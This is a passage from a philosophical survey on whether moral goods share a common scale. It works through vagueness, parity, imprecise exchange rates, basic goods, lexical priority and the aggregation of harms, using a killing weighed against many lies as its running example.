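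Broome has since accepted that the collapsing principle is not always true. In Luke Elson's counterexample, he prefers a holiday in any large country to one in any country that is not large, and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely is not, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, and France might be better than Ireland, so by the principle France is definitely better, which requires France to be definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large, which is a contradiction.

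Broome replies that the example is highly contrived and contains no hard incommensurateness, since countries neither better nor worse than France are just as good as France. He still thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases. *A more plausible collapsing principle* (Herlitz and Andersson 2018) proposes a weaker version to avoid such counterexamples. As Broome states it, Y need only be definitely either worse than X or equal to it. This version would also rule out a hard range, but Broome sees no independent reason to believe it. His original argument is now suggestive at best.

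Broome's newer argument is about degrees. Suppose there are four sharpenings, with rates of 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million lies to a killing. A campaign of 50,000 lies is worse than the killing on one of the four, and a campaign of 5 million is worse on three. This fits the intuition that the larger campaign comes closer to being worse than the killing. If both campaigns were in a hard range, neither would be worse than the killing, and that verdict would not distinguish them. Broome admits that a defender of hard incommensurateness could account for degrees in another way. For instance, the defender could say that the larger campaign needs fewer additional lies to become worse.

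Chang argues that hard comparisons differ from borderline cases. If Jack must sort a borderline bald man into "bald" or "not bald", and nothing depends on the result, he may as well flip a coin. If Jill sorts the man the other way, they have no real disagreement. But suppose they must say whether keeping a certain promise is morally better than bringing great happiness to many people. Flipping a coin would then be inappropriate, and if they answered differently, they would have a real disagreement.

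The contrast is weaker than it looks. Chang allows that people may reasonably argue about who counts as bald if, say, their taxes depend on it, so her test must leave out practical stakes. That is easy for baldness but much harder for killing. People might refuse to flip a coin because killing is grave, not because "worse" has a definite application. Chang would answer that her argument applies equally to trivial choices, such as which of two china patterns is prettier.

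In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson defends the vagueness view without the collapsing principle, arguing that the view can explain most of the puzzling features of these cases. In *Incommensurability and vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) builds a formal model that allows both vagueness and incommensurability in the encyclopedia's sense. If such a model is coherent, showing that "worse" is vague does not show that vagueness is the whole explanation.

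### Rough equality, parity and incomparability

Parfit thought that comparisons can be imprecise even when no word is vague and no fact is missing. In his example, two poets and a novelist compete for a literary prize. The second poet is slightly better than the first, and neither the first poet nor the novelist is worse than the other. The second poet need not be better than the novelist, because the first poet and the novelist may be only "roughly equal". Parfit described this imprecision as "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts".

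Parfit's term "rough equality" is misleading, because two wrongs can be roughly equal, as a killing and a million lies could be, even when they differ greatly and the choice between them matters. Unlike real equality, rough equality is also not transitive. A killing could be roughly equal both to a million lies and to two million, even though two million lies are plainly worse than one million.

Chang therefore argues that "on a par" is a fourth relation, alongside better, worse and equal, rather than a loose form of equality. She suggests that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and that they are too different to be equally creative, but that they can still be compared. To show this, she imagines a series of sculptors from Michelangelo down to the very bad Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those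 two are comparable. A small change in one respect seems too slight to make comparable things incomparable, so as we go back up the series one step at a time, Mozart remains comparable with each sculptor, including Michelangelo.

This argument, which Chang calls the Chaining Argument, applies well to lies. One lie is comparable with one killing because it is less bad. If adding a lie never makes a comparable pair incomparable, a million lies are also comparable with one killing. If neither the million lies nor the killing is worse, and they are not equally bad, they must be on a par.

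The first of Chang's two limits on the argument is that each step must change only the amount of something already present. A salary that rises by small steps may eventually bring membership of a rich elite, which is a new consideration. Similarly, a million lies may destroy public trust, which no single lie could do. Counting only the deceptions avoids this problem, but then the comparison is not with a real campaign.

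The second limit is that we must be able to balance the considerations against each other. Chang's example of a comparison by rule is the Pareto rule, on which one state of affairs is better than another only if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. If two people have welfare levels of 10 and 9 in one state and 9 and 10 in another, the rule does not rank the states. Raising the 9 in the second state to 10 makes that state better, so here a small change does turn incomparability into comparability. Anyone who thinks that killing and lying cannot be balanced at all will say that comparing the two is a case of this kind.

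Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the Chaining Argument depends on the vagueness of "comparable". Similar reasoning would prove that one grain of sand is a heap, because removing a single grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. Chang replies that things are either comparable or not, with no degrees in between, though she isn't certain that this is decisive. Elson argues that her defence addresses only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument.

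Parity is also hard to define. Chang compares the difference between things on a par to the distance between London and Glasgow, which is 345 air miles but favours neither city. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, objects that distance belongs to pairs of places, so neither city can be "distancier" than the other in the way that one can be further north. Carlson instead defines parity using only the relation "better than".

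We can state Carlson's definition of parity for wrongs using "worse than". Suppose that a killing is worse than any campaign of fewer than 10,000 lies, that any campaign of more than 10 million is worse than the killing, and that neither is worse in between. A campaign of exactly 10 million lies is not worse than the killing, but anything worse than that campaign is. In Carlson's terms, it is "almost" worse than the killing. It is also worse than a campaign of one million lies. For Carlson, the killing and the campaign of one million lies are on a par because neither is worse, they are not equally bad, and a third thing is worse than one of them and almost worse than the other. This makes parity much less mysterious, although someone who denies that there is a fourth relation could accept the pattern and dispute only the name.

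Raz concluded instead that the lawyer's and the clarinettist's careers are incomparable, since the three usual relations fail. A defender of this view has to explain how incomparability begins in the case of lies and killings. One lie is comparable with one killing, so the two kinds of wrong are not incomparable as such. Incomparability must begin somewhere as the lies accumulate, and it is odd that one more lie should make the lies and the killing incomparable. They can say that the starting point is vague, or that some rule decides when the two can be compared. But if enough lies are worse than the killing, as Pruss assumes in his reply about the election case, incomparability must also end somewhere. Parity is a more natural account of a gap with both a beginning and an end.

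### Imprecise exchange rates

The figures of 10,000 and 10 million can also define an imprecise exchange rate, a set of acceptable rates instead of a single one. One wrong is worse than another if it is worse at every acceptable rate. If every rate from 10,000 to 10 million lies per killing is acceptable, we can compare a campaign with a killing by checking only the lowest and highest rates.

| Lies in the campaign | At 10,000 lies per killing | At 10 million lies per killing | Verdict |
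|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Killing is worse | Killing is worse | Killing is worse |
| 50,000 | Lies are worse | Killing is worse | Neither is worse |
| 5 million | Lies are worse | Killing is worse | Neither is worse |
| 20 million | Lies are worse | Lies are worse | Lies are worse |

Allowing more than one exchange rate explains the small-improvement argument. Adding 100,000 lies to a campaign of a million makes the campaign worse at every rate, but the larger campaign is still worse than the killing at some rates and less bad at others.

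Elliott Thornley's *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* (2022) develops the idea of imprecise exchange rates to compare populations that differ in size and in how well their members live. Thornley credits Rabinowicz with a similar formal treatment. He introduces the idea with the example of a child who may have jelly only after eating a hundred peas. The bargain may be neither worth taking nor worth refusing, and that may still be true with one pea fewer.

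In Thornley's simplest version, a life contains only happiness and suffering, measured on separate scales. He supposes that the two weights add up to 1 and that the weight on happiness can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. One unit of suffering then cancels out somewhere between two-thirds of a unit and one and a half units of happiness. Suppose one life has 4 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and another has 10 of happiness and 6 of suffering. The second has 6 more units of happiness and 5 more of suffering, or 1.2 extra units of happiness for each extra unit of suffering. This is inside the range, so neither life is better. Raising the second life's happiness to 10.5 units would improve it, but it would be better than the first only with more than 11.5.

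Thornley's view uses a set of exchange rates, which is better than giving each thing a blurred value. Suppose that a killing counts for 1,000,000 and a lie counts for anything from 0.1 to 100, which gives the same range of rates as before. A million lies then count for 100,000 to 100 million, and 1.1 million lies count for 110,000 to 110 million. These intervals overlap almost entirely, so 1.1 million lies are no worse than a million if "worse" means having an interval wholly above the other. A set of rates avoids this result because each rate applies to both numbers of lies, which makes 1.1 million lies worse at every rate. *Parity, interval value, and choice* gives a mathematical proof that representing values by intervals is incompatible with parity.

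A set of rates does not settle which explanation of the gap is right. If the rates are different ways of making a vague word precise, then at a million lies it is neither true nor false that the killing is worse, whereas if they represent parity, it is false. Only the wording of the table's last column would differ.

The imprecise rate also has sharp edges. With 10 million lies, neither the campaign nor the killing is worse, but with one more lie the campaign is worse. The exact rate seemed doubtful because one lie could change which was worse, and the imprecise rate has two points where one lie makes a difference. The change at each point is smaller, though, because one lie no longer takes the campaign all the way from less bad than the killing to worse. Someone who finds even these edges too sharp can make them vague, as Rabinowicz's model allows.

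Another difficulty is that the gap can hide real losses. Suppose that a million lies would prevent one killing, and that this rate falls within the range where preventing the killing is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. If the people who tell these lies also tell five million pointless ones, the total of six million lies for one killing is still inside the range. The wasteful plan is therefore still no worse than doing nothing, although it is much worse than the same plan without the waste. Thornley discusses a problem of this kind, which Broome raised against other theories of population. On some of those theories, adding enough lives that contain nothing good or bad could cancel the advantage of an excellent population over a terrible one. With imprecise rates, only something bad can offset a good, so such lives cancel nothing. The five million pointless lies are bad, but adding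 them does not change how the plan compares with doing nothing.

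## Is there reason to think moral goods lack a common scale, and how could one choose without one?

People may be unable to say whether a million lies are worse than one killing because they can't find the answer, because "worse" is vague, or because the two are on a par. None of these explanations gives a reason to expect moral goods to lack a common scale. Philosophers who give such a reason usually appeal to the variety of goods, to what friendship demands, or to how people judge particular lies.

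### Different kinds of value

The best-known argument starts from the variety of things people value. In *Incommensurability, Incomparability and Prudence*, the philosopher Koons quotes Isaiah Berlin's remark that "human goals are many, not all of them comparable". Berlin also denied that a single scale could grade them all. Liberty and equality are good in different ways, so it is hard to see what unit could measure both. Killing and lying also seem bad in different ways, since one ends a life and the other misleads somebody.

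The variety of goods alone does not rule out ranking them. A basketball coach can rank players who differ in height and speed, although height and speed have no common unit. Ruth Chang replies to Berlin's argument with extreme cases, which she calls nominal–notable comparisons. A trivial amount of one good is plainly worth less than a great amount of another, however different the two goods are. Similarly, one white lie is less bad than one murder. Koons makes the same point by comparing saving a young person's life with a trivial instance of play.

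This reply shows that different goods can sometimes be ranked, but not that they share a cardinal scale or that anyone can rank a murder against a million white lies.

Koons also considers a more exact argument from variety, based on the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. The argument replaces each voter's ranking of the options with a ranking according to one good. Suppose a town can afford only one of a library, a hostel for the homeless and a park, and that the rankings according to three goods are as follows.

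| Good | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Library | Hostel | Park |
| Health | Hostel | Park | Library |
| Play | Park | Library | Hostel |

The library beats the hostel on two goods out of three, the hostel beats the park on two, and the park beats the library on two. Going by the majority of goods therefore gives no best option. Arrow proved that other rules fail too. When there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of separate rankings into one complete and consistent ranking while meeting three conditions:

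- An option that is better on every good must come out better overall.
- The comparison between two options must depend only on how each good ranks those two.
- No single good may always decide the result.

The theorem assumes that we know only how the options rank on each good. If we also knew that the hostel would do far more for health than the library would do for knowledge, we could reasonably choose the hostel. But this compares amounts of different goods, which believers in incommensurability say we cannot do. So they must accept gaps in the overall ranking, let one good always determine the ranking, or give up another of Arrow's conditions. Koons points out that even then the theorem supports only some gaps. It does not show that different goods can never be ranked.

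Moral dilemmas are weaker evidence that moral goods lack a common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Sartre's story of a pupil who had to choose between joining the Free French Forces and staying with his mother. Whichever he chose, he would lose something his choice could not replace. But James Griffin pointed out that such a loss can occur even when one option is clearly better. Someone who prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate may still miss the chocolate. In the same way, a householder may regret lying to a murderer and still be sure the lie was right.

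### Basic goods

Germain Grisez, John Finnis and Joseph Boyle, the leading New Natural Law theorists, make a much stronger claim than Berlin's. They list seven or eight basic goods, including life and health, knowledge, play, friendship and religion, and hold that none is better than another. Finnis extends the claim to different forms of the same good. On his view, we cannot rationally rank a beach holiday and a mountain holiday either, because each has some appeal that the other lacks.

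The claim that moral goods lack a common scale is partly an argument against consequentialism. If "the most good" has no definite meaning, the instruction to produce it is senseless. Koons replies that although consequentialism needs a common scale, people can reject consequentialism without rejecting the scale. They might accept constraints on producing the most good, or be persuaded by Bernard Williams's argument that consequentialism threatens personal integrity.

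Boyle, Grisez and Olaf Tollefsen also argue from free will. If one option were better in every respect that mattered, choosing the other would make no sense, so a free choice must be between options that reason cannot rank. Koons answers that the options need only seem unranked to the person choosing. Someone might choose freely between two treatments without knowing that one is better. He adds that people can choose which features of an option to attend to, and so influence which option looks better to them.

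Natural-law theorists think a person can choose between goods without a common scale. Feelings or earlier commitments may favor one good, a moral rule may forbid one option, or one good may depend on another, as all future enjoyment depends on staying alive. These theorists can therefore condemn killing for fun because a rule forbids it, without ranking life above play.

Rescue is harder to explain without a common scale. Suppose someone must abandon a chess game to save a drowning stranger. The Golden Rule asks whether the player would accept being left to drown for the sake of another person's game. Finnis concedes that applying this rule means comparing burdens, and says that we compare them by feeling because we cannot do so by reason. Koons objects that feelings guide us rationally only as evidence that something really is good or bad. If losing a life is not really worse than losing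 a game, the player's horror at drowning cannot be evidence that it is, and so cannot rationally guide the choice.

He thinks commitments work no better, because Finnis and his colleagues allow people to change them. A person who has put music before sport for years may reverse the order tomorrow.

Koons's explanation of how different goods compare is less convincing than his criticisms. He suggests that great excellence in painting somehow contains the value of mediocre singing, and that goods rank by their place in a hierarchy from non-living things up to participation in the life of God. A person could be certain that the stranger matters more than the chess game without accepting either suggestion.

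### Refusing to name a price

Joseph Raz argued that some relationships require people to treat certain goods as incommensurable. His example is an offer of a large sum of money to leave one's spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and Raz's explanation is that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of having the relationship. He denies that they are indignant because companionship is worth more than money. If it were, anyone who took the money would be acting against reason, and he thinks they need not be. In his view, people who do compare the two may live well but are not capable of companionship.

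*Incommensurability and moral value* (Reiff, 2013) uses the example of selling children. If parents refused to sell a child only because the child was worth more than any sum, they should be glad to buy one. But both offers appal them.

Chang objects that parents do trade time with their children for money, for instance by taking a better-paid job in another city and coming home at weekends. Reiff replies that these parents have given up time but have not transferred the relationship to anyone else. He applies the same distinction to ransom. Parents who pay what a kidnapper demands have not set a price on their child, but parents who haggle over a sum they can afford have come close to doing so.

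The distinction explains the indignation but doesn't show that no exchange rate exists. A father who would take the distant job for an extra $50,000 a year, but not for an extra $500, has put bounds on what the lost weekdays are worth to him. He might still think that a good father never works out the exact figure. An exchange rate can exist even if there is a rule against calculating it.

Raz's argument also fits killing badly. He thinks a person who takes the money has chosen a different kind of life and has not made a mistake, but few people would say this of someone who kills for money.

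Elizabeth Anderson gives a more general reason for refusing to compare. According to the encyclopedia, she holds that a comparison with no practical purpose is neither true nor false, and she calls ranking all works of art "foolish, boring, and stultifying". Chang replies that occasions for such comparisons do arise. Alexander Pruss's candidate, who could save lives by lying to the whole electorate, has a practical reason to compare one killing with a million lies, though that comparison may look just as pointless.

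### Lies between lawyers

The legal philosopher Alan Strudler thinks that incommensurability is an ordinary part of everyday decisions, even of deciding how much sugar to put in a cake. His main example, in *Incommensurable Goods, Rightful Lies, and the Wrongness of Fraud*, is about lying. A defendant has authorised a lawyer to settle a case for anything under $100,000, and the other side's lawyer asks whether the client would pay $90,000. A truthful yes ends any hope of paying less, and even hesitating may give the answer away, so the lawyer says no.

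A legal economist would ask whether banning lies about how much a negotiator is willing to pay does more good than harm. These lies are hard to prove, so a ban would be expensive and deter few people. Strudler objects that this calculation assumes the money gained by lying counts as a benefit, without first asking whether the lie wrongs anyone.

Strudler illustrates the point with a hundred sadists stranded on an island with a dying child. Torturing the child would give them great pleasure and also stop them from attacking one another in frustration. But the more they would enjoy the torture, the worse it seems. He concludes that we should not weigh their pleasure at all, even at a low value.

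For lies, he asks whether the speaker interferes with the listener's autonomy (the ability to make one's own choices) or treats the listener unfairly. He thinks that lies about a client's limit often do neither when both lawyers are experienced. Each knows that such lies are normal and can decide whether to believe them, and both benefit from a practice that lets them exchange hints without exposing their clients' limits. A used-car dealer who tells the same kind of lie to a naive young buyer acts wrongly. Neither judgement depends on how much good the lie would do.

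Someone who believes in a common scale can reply that we should exclude the tainted gains and then compare what remains. Strudler considers this comparison empty, because deciding what to exclude already settles the moral question. He adds that explaining every judgement of "better" by a comparison leads to an infinite regress. If one option is better because it respects autonomy more, then respecting autonomy must be better than not respecting it because of some further property, and so on. But a utilitarian can stop the regress at happiness, which utilitarians consider good in itself.

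The more serious problem is that Strudler's questions settle a choice only when one option passes and the other fails. When a murderer comes to the door asking for his victim, lying interferes with the murderer's choices, and telling the truth gets a man killed. The householder can know that the lie interferes with someone's autonomy and still not know whether this matters more than a life.

Strudler also uses "commensurable" and "comparable" interchangeably, which makes his conclusion look broader than it is. The sadist example shows that a constraint can make the amount of good irrelevant, but someone could accept that constraint and still believe in an exact exchange rate between any two goods that do count.

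### Can compensation undo a wrong?

Reiff thinks nobody could discover whether moral goods are commensurable, because people must take a position on this before they can have a morality of the familiar kind. He compares that position to the rule that determines what counts as law in a legal system. Courts can accept or reject the rule, but it is neither legally true nor legally false.

His argument imagines a world in which everything is replaceable, even people, and enough of one good can always make up for the loss of another. In this world a person can:

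1. do no wrong;
2. do wrong and compensate the victims fully; or
3. do wrong and pay nothing.

Full compensation leaves victims indifferent between not being wronged and being wronged and then compensated. Reiff concludes that a potential wrongdoer would then have no reason to prefer not wronging them, and morality would become a list of prices. But most people think torture is wrong even if the torturer fully compensates the victim. Reiff infers that they already believe some losses cannot be compensated.

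This inference is doubtful. Suppose someone takes a woman's car without asking and leaves another that she likes exactly as much. She has lost nothing overall, but she can still complain that the decision was hers to make. In Strudler's example, a seller offers a car for $5,000 with the whole truth about it, or for $4,600 if the buyer lets the seller lie about one minor part. A buyer who takes the second offer has sold permission to lie for $400. A seller who lied without permission and later handed over $400 would still have wronged the buyer.

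Reiff answers that if two courses of action have the same effects, and those effects came about in the same way, there is no moral difference between them. But here the effects came about differently, because in one case someone acted without permission. A constraint against acting without permission explains why that act is wrong, without requiring that any good lack an exchange rate.

Reiff also needs to show that goods cannot be ranked without being measured, because an ordinal ranking alone would prevent full compensation. He considers two possible ways of ranking without measuring, lexical priority and infinite value, and argues that both rely on a common scale. He doesn't discuss plain ordinal rankings, such as the hardness scale for minerals. If killing is worse than lying only in this ordinal sense, no number of lies need equal a killing, and Reiff could not write his price list.

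### The case for ranking everything

Some philosophers, including Donald Regan and Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, hold that any two goods can be ranked. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue that language leaves no room for gaps in such rankings, citing inferences that English speakers find obviously valid, such as "The theft is not as bad as the killing, so the killing is worse." If some wrongs were unranked, with neither worse and the two not equally bad, inferences of this form would sometimes fail.

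One objection is that "better" often combines several qualities. One novelist may be better at suspense and another at social insight, and it is hard to believe that the meaning of "better novelist" settles how much insight makes up for a dull plot. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl reply that such cases are vague. People say that neither of two comedians is funnier but that they aren't equally funny, just as they say that a balding man is neither bald nor not bald. Listeners don't take such remarks literally, but understand them as describing a borderline case.

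If this is right, their view has much the same practical result as John Broome's account of vagueness. The meaning of "worse" would still not settle whether someone should tell a million lies to prevent a killing.

### Choosing between unranked options

A complete ranking is appealing partly because it seems to make every choice justifiable. Suppose a choice is justified only if the chosen option is at least as good as every alternative. Then nobody can justify choosing either of two unranked options. The economist Amartya Sen defended a weaker rule, which requires only that no alternative is better. If telling a million lies would prevent a killing, and telling them and not telling them are unranked at that rate, the rule permits either. Chang accepts something similar for options on a par, but thinks nobody can make an objectively rational choice between options that are truly incomparable.

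Reiff proposes choosing without comparing the options. We can recognise that a joke is funny without ranking it against other jokes, and he thinks we can likewise recognise a right act by whether it meets certain criteria. But he admits that nobody has yet set out such criteria in full. And if both options met them, we would have to either refine the criteria or accept that both options are permissible.

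Sen's rule can permit a series of choices that makes things worse. Suppose an official can decide which of several wrongs other people will commit, and looks only at outcomes. As things stand, people will tell a million lies. The official may switch to one killing, because it is not worse than the lies, and then from the killing to 1.1 million lies, because they are not worse than the killing. These two steps add 100,000 lies with no benefit. The official would now be justified in paying a small fee to return to the original million, and could then repeat the cycle, paying each time, in what philosophers call a money pump.

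Broome answers that an official who chooses the killing over a million lies also decides to choose it over anything worse than a million lies. The official can change course later only by rejecting the earlier choice. Chang answers that when the existing reasons don't settle a choice, a person can commit to one option and so create a new reason to stick with it.

Either answer stops the pump if people follow it, but it also makes the right choice depend on the past. Suppose two officials now face the same choice between one killing and 1.1 million lies, and only one of them earlier turned down a campaign of a million lies. That official is not permitted to choose the larger campaign, but the other is. This is odd if only outcomes matter, but promises also make the right choice depend on the past.

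Risk makes the choice harder. Suppose a nurse can calm a patient with a small lie that slightly lowers the chance of dying in surgery. Knowing only that a death is worse than a lie does not tell the nurse whether to lie, but a range of exchange rates often does. Suppose a death is as bad as somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million such lies. If the lie lowers the risk by 1 in 1,000, the reduction is worth at least 10 lies, so the nurse should lie. If it lowers the risk by 1 in 100 million, the reduction is worth at most a tenth of a lie, so the nurse should not. If it lowers the risk by 1 in a million, the reduction is worth between a hundredth of a lie and 10 lies, and either choice is permissible.

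### Taking the sugar

The philosopher Caspar Hare devised a case in which it seems wrong even to say that either option may be chosen. The case involves two unranked options, such as Raz's legal and musical careers, and a small improvement to each, such as an extra $1,000 in salary. A coin toss decides the result.

| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| With the extra money | Law plus $1,000 | Music plus $1,000 |
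| Without it | Music | Law |

Hare concludes that one should "take the sugar", because both choices give a 50% chance of each career and the first adds $1,000 for certain. One might doubt this because, however the coin lands, the first choice does not lead to a better career than the second would have. An extra $1,000 is not enough to make either career better than the other.

The view that exchange rates are imprecise supports him. Let L and M be the values of the two careers at one acceptable rate, and let s be the value of the extra money. The first choice is worth (L + s)/2 + (M + s)/2, and the second is worth L/2 + M/2. The first is better by s, whatever L and M are.

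The same conclusion follows from the principle of Stochastic Dominance. One gamble is better than another if, for every possible outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of a result at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome a higher chance. Here both choices give a 50% chance of a result at least as good as the plain legal career, and a 50% chance of one at least as good as the plain musical career. Only taking the money gives any chance of a result at least as good as either improved career. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend the principle in cases like Hare's. Other philosophers still hold that nobody has to take the money, because taking it never leads to a better result than the alternative would have.

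### An argument from two people's prospects

A variation on Hare's case can be used to argue that no options are unranked. In *Share the Sugar*, later retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are unranked, and remain so when the artist's life is slightly improved. One coin toss decides which lives two people, here called Ann and Ben, will lead.

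| Lottery | Person | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | Artist | Banker |
| 1 | Ben | Banker | Artist |
| 2 | Ann | Improved artist | Banker |
| 2 | Ben | Improved artist | Banker |

Lottery 2 seems better for both of them. In either lottery, each has a 50% chance of a banker's life and a 50% chance of an artist's life, but Lottery 2 improves the artist's life. According to a principle that Tarsney and colleagues call Personal Good, a lottery that gives some people better prospects and everyone else equally good ones is better overall.

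But Lottery 1 always produces one artist and one banker, while Lottery 2 produces either two improved artists or two bankers. If the two lives are unranked, neither outcome of Lottery 2 is better than any outcome of Lottery 1. Tarsney and colleagues' second principle, Negative Dominance, is that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than one of the other's. So Lottery 2 is not better, which contradicts Personal Good. They conclude that anyone who accepts both principles and some modest assumptions must deny that the two lives are unranked. They extend the argument to many unranked comparisons between whole populations.

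Each principle has critics. Some egalitarians reject Personal Good because it considers each person's prospects separately and ignores whether people end up equal. But Tarsney and colleagues think that people who believe some options are unranked would most naturally give up Negative Dominance. An example with imprecise rates shows why. Let a and b be the values of the artist's and banker's lives at some acceptable rate, and s the value of the improvement. Lottery 1 always produces a + b. Lottery 2 produces either 2a + 2s or 2b, which average a + b + s. Lottery 2 is therefore better at every acceptable rate, although neither of its outcomes is better than a + b at every acceptable rate.

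Philosophers who say that nobody has to take the sugar rely on a stronger version of Negative Dominance, so if they gave up Negative Dominance they would have to give up that position too. The calculation also works only for people who accept some set of rates, however wide. Someone who thinks that no rate connects the two lives must either deny that Lottery 2 is better, although it improves both people's prospects, or find another explanation of why it is better.

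## Could one killing be worse than any number of lies?

The imprecise exchange rates described above all have an upper end. If a killing is at most as bad as 10 million lies, then 20 million lies are worse than a killing. Many people would reject any such limit because they think a killing is worse than all the lies anyone has ever told.

People who think one killing is worse than any number of lies give killing lexical priority over lying. John Rawls coined the term, which alludes to the order of words in a dictionary, where "azure" comes before "bad" because of its first letter, whatever letters follow. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025), defines one moral requirement as having lexical priority over another if violating it once is worse than violating the other any number of times.

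### Lives and headaches

Philosophers usually discuss headaches instead of lies, because headaches are easier to count and much alike. Suppose someone must either kill an innocent person or give each of many people a mild, brief headache. According to the principle of "lives over headaches", they should choose the headaches, however many there are. Judith Jarvis Thomson called this "obviously true", and several other philosophers count it as part of common sense. The legal writer Starkie made a claim of the same form in 1824, that nobody may deliberately convict an innocent person, however many guilty people this would help to convict.

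It could be wrong to kill one person to prevent headaches, however many, for either of two reasons. A death might be a worse outcome than any number of headaches. Or, as Norcross (1997) points out in *Comparing Harms*, enough headaches might be the worse outcome, but a moral constraint could still forbid the killing. Arguments about adding up harms bear only on the first reason, but risk is a problem for both.

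If every headache adds the same amount of badness, a death can be a worse outcome than any number of headaches only if its disvalue is infinite. Let d be the disvalue of a headache and D the disvalue of a death. If D is finite, any number of headaches above D/d is worse than the death. Even if D is 1,000,000 and d is one billionth, more than a quadrillion headaches would be worse than the death.

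A death can outweigh any number of headaches without having infinite weight if each headache counts half as much as the one before, as lies did in an earlier example. But the tenth person's headache would then count only 1/512 as much as the first person's, though it hurts just as much. Smith thinks this unequal treatment is a serious drawback. Counting later lies for less seems easier to accept if one speaker tells them all to one listener, since the hundredth lie may betray the listener less than the first, but it is no easier to accept if the speaker lies to a hundred strangers.

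### A chain of smaller harms

Norcross argues that anyone who judges acts by their outcomes should accept that enough headaches are worse than a death. He begins with harms that are close in size. A mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache, but it would be better for one person to sprain an ankle than for billions to have headaches. Likewise, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and enough severe mutilations are worse than one death.

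These judgements form a chain. Suppose that 1,000 cases of each harm are worse than one case of the harm above it.

| Harm | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Death | 1 |
| Severe mutilation | 1,000 |
| Broken ankle | 1 million |
| Sprained ankle | 1 billion |
| Mild headache | 1 trillion |

Each row is worse than the row above. "Worse than" seems to be transitive, so each row is also worse than every row further up, and a trillion headaches are worse than one death. Anyone who finds a step too large can add more harms in between. A trillion headaches is more than a hundred for each person alive, so someone could accept the conclusion and hardly ever face a choice that depends on it.

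Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, is known for a more extreme example. He would rather one person be tortured for 50 years than a googolplex people each get a speck of dust in the eye. A googolplex is 1 followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros.

A similar chain connects killing to some lies. A killer takes all the time the victim had left. Someone who secretly drugs a victim into a 40-year coma takes nearly as much, and the coma could instead last ten years, one year, a day or an hour. An hour's unconsciousness is not much worse than an hour wasted on an errand because of a lie. Harmless lies fall outside this chain, so a person could accept the chain and still think that no number of them is as bad as a killing.

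The simplest reply is that the chain breaks somewhere, most likely at death, which many people think is special. Norcross answers that these people must think it worse for one person to die than for every sentient being in the universe to be severely mutilated. The coma makes a break at death even harder to defend, because a coma that lasts until the victim dies of old age takes away almost everything that a killing does. A break further down the chain would have to fall between two harms of nearly the same size.

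Another reply is that each step holds when the greater harm happens once, but not when it happens many times. Perhaps 1,000 sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, but no number of sprains is worse than a million broken ankles. This would be true if the total badness of sprains had a low enough ceiling.

We can test this reply by replacing the broken ankles one at a time, each time healing one and giving sprains to 1,000 people who were well. If each replacement makes things worse whatever is happening to everyone else, then a million replacements, which produce a billion sprains, also make things worse. The phrase "whatever is happening to everyone else" expresses separability, the principle that when comparing two outcomes we may ignore the people they do not affect. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) shows that separability and some modest further assumptions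 are incompatible with the view that some amount of one good is better than any amount of another.

Yudkowsky appeals to a similar idea in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (2008), arguing that the value of saving a life doesn't depend on how many people live on the other side of the planet. A drawback of giving up separability is that how bad a headache is could then depend on how many strangers have headaches in places the sufferer will never visit.

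### Adding up only comparable harms

One objection is that harms to different people never add up. When the blogger Bentham's Bulldog defended Yudkowsky's conclusion in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (2026), a reader commented that a trillion specks in a trillion eyes are a trillion separate events, which no single mind experiences together. This is true, but nobody experiences five deaths together either. If the objection shows that the specks don't add up, it also shows that five deaths are no worse than one.

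Limited aggregation is an attempt to keep the judgement about five deaths and reject the one about the specks. On this view, we add up harms to different people only if they are close enough in size to the gravest harm at stake. Broken legs may count against a death if there are enough of them, but headaches do not. Headaches do count when the gravest harm is a sprained ankle.

Under limited aggregation, every step in Norcross's chain holds, because each step compares harms of similar severity. His conclusion does not follow, because it compares headaches with a death. The view's verdicts on pairs of options are therefore not transitive.

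Norcross uses a runaway trolley to illustrate the problem. In a simplified version, the driver must take one of three tracks. On the left track one person will die, on the middle track a million people will break their legs, and on the right track ten billion people will get mild headaches. Suppose the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs better than the headaches, and the headaches better than the death. Then every track is worse than one of the others, and the driver has no permissible choice.

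Limited aggregation can give the driver an answer. In its simplest version, the driver finds the gravest harm at stake, the death, and ignores any harm too small to count against it. This leaves the right track with no harm that counts, so the driver takes it. But suppose a fallen tree blocks the left track. The gravest remaining harm is a broken leg, so the headaches count again, and the driver must take the middle track. Blocking a track that the driver would not have taken has changed which of the other two the driver should take.

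Some philosophers reject transitivity for other reasons. Warren Quinn imagined a man attached to a device that delivers electric current at settings from 0 to 1,000. He gets $10,000 each time he moves up a setting, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. He therefore prefers each setting to the one before, but at 1,000 he is in such pain that he would return all the money to go back to 0. Norcross replies that some of the steps must make him worse off even if he can't notice it, because he goes from not screaming at 0 to screaming at 1,000.

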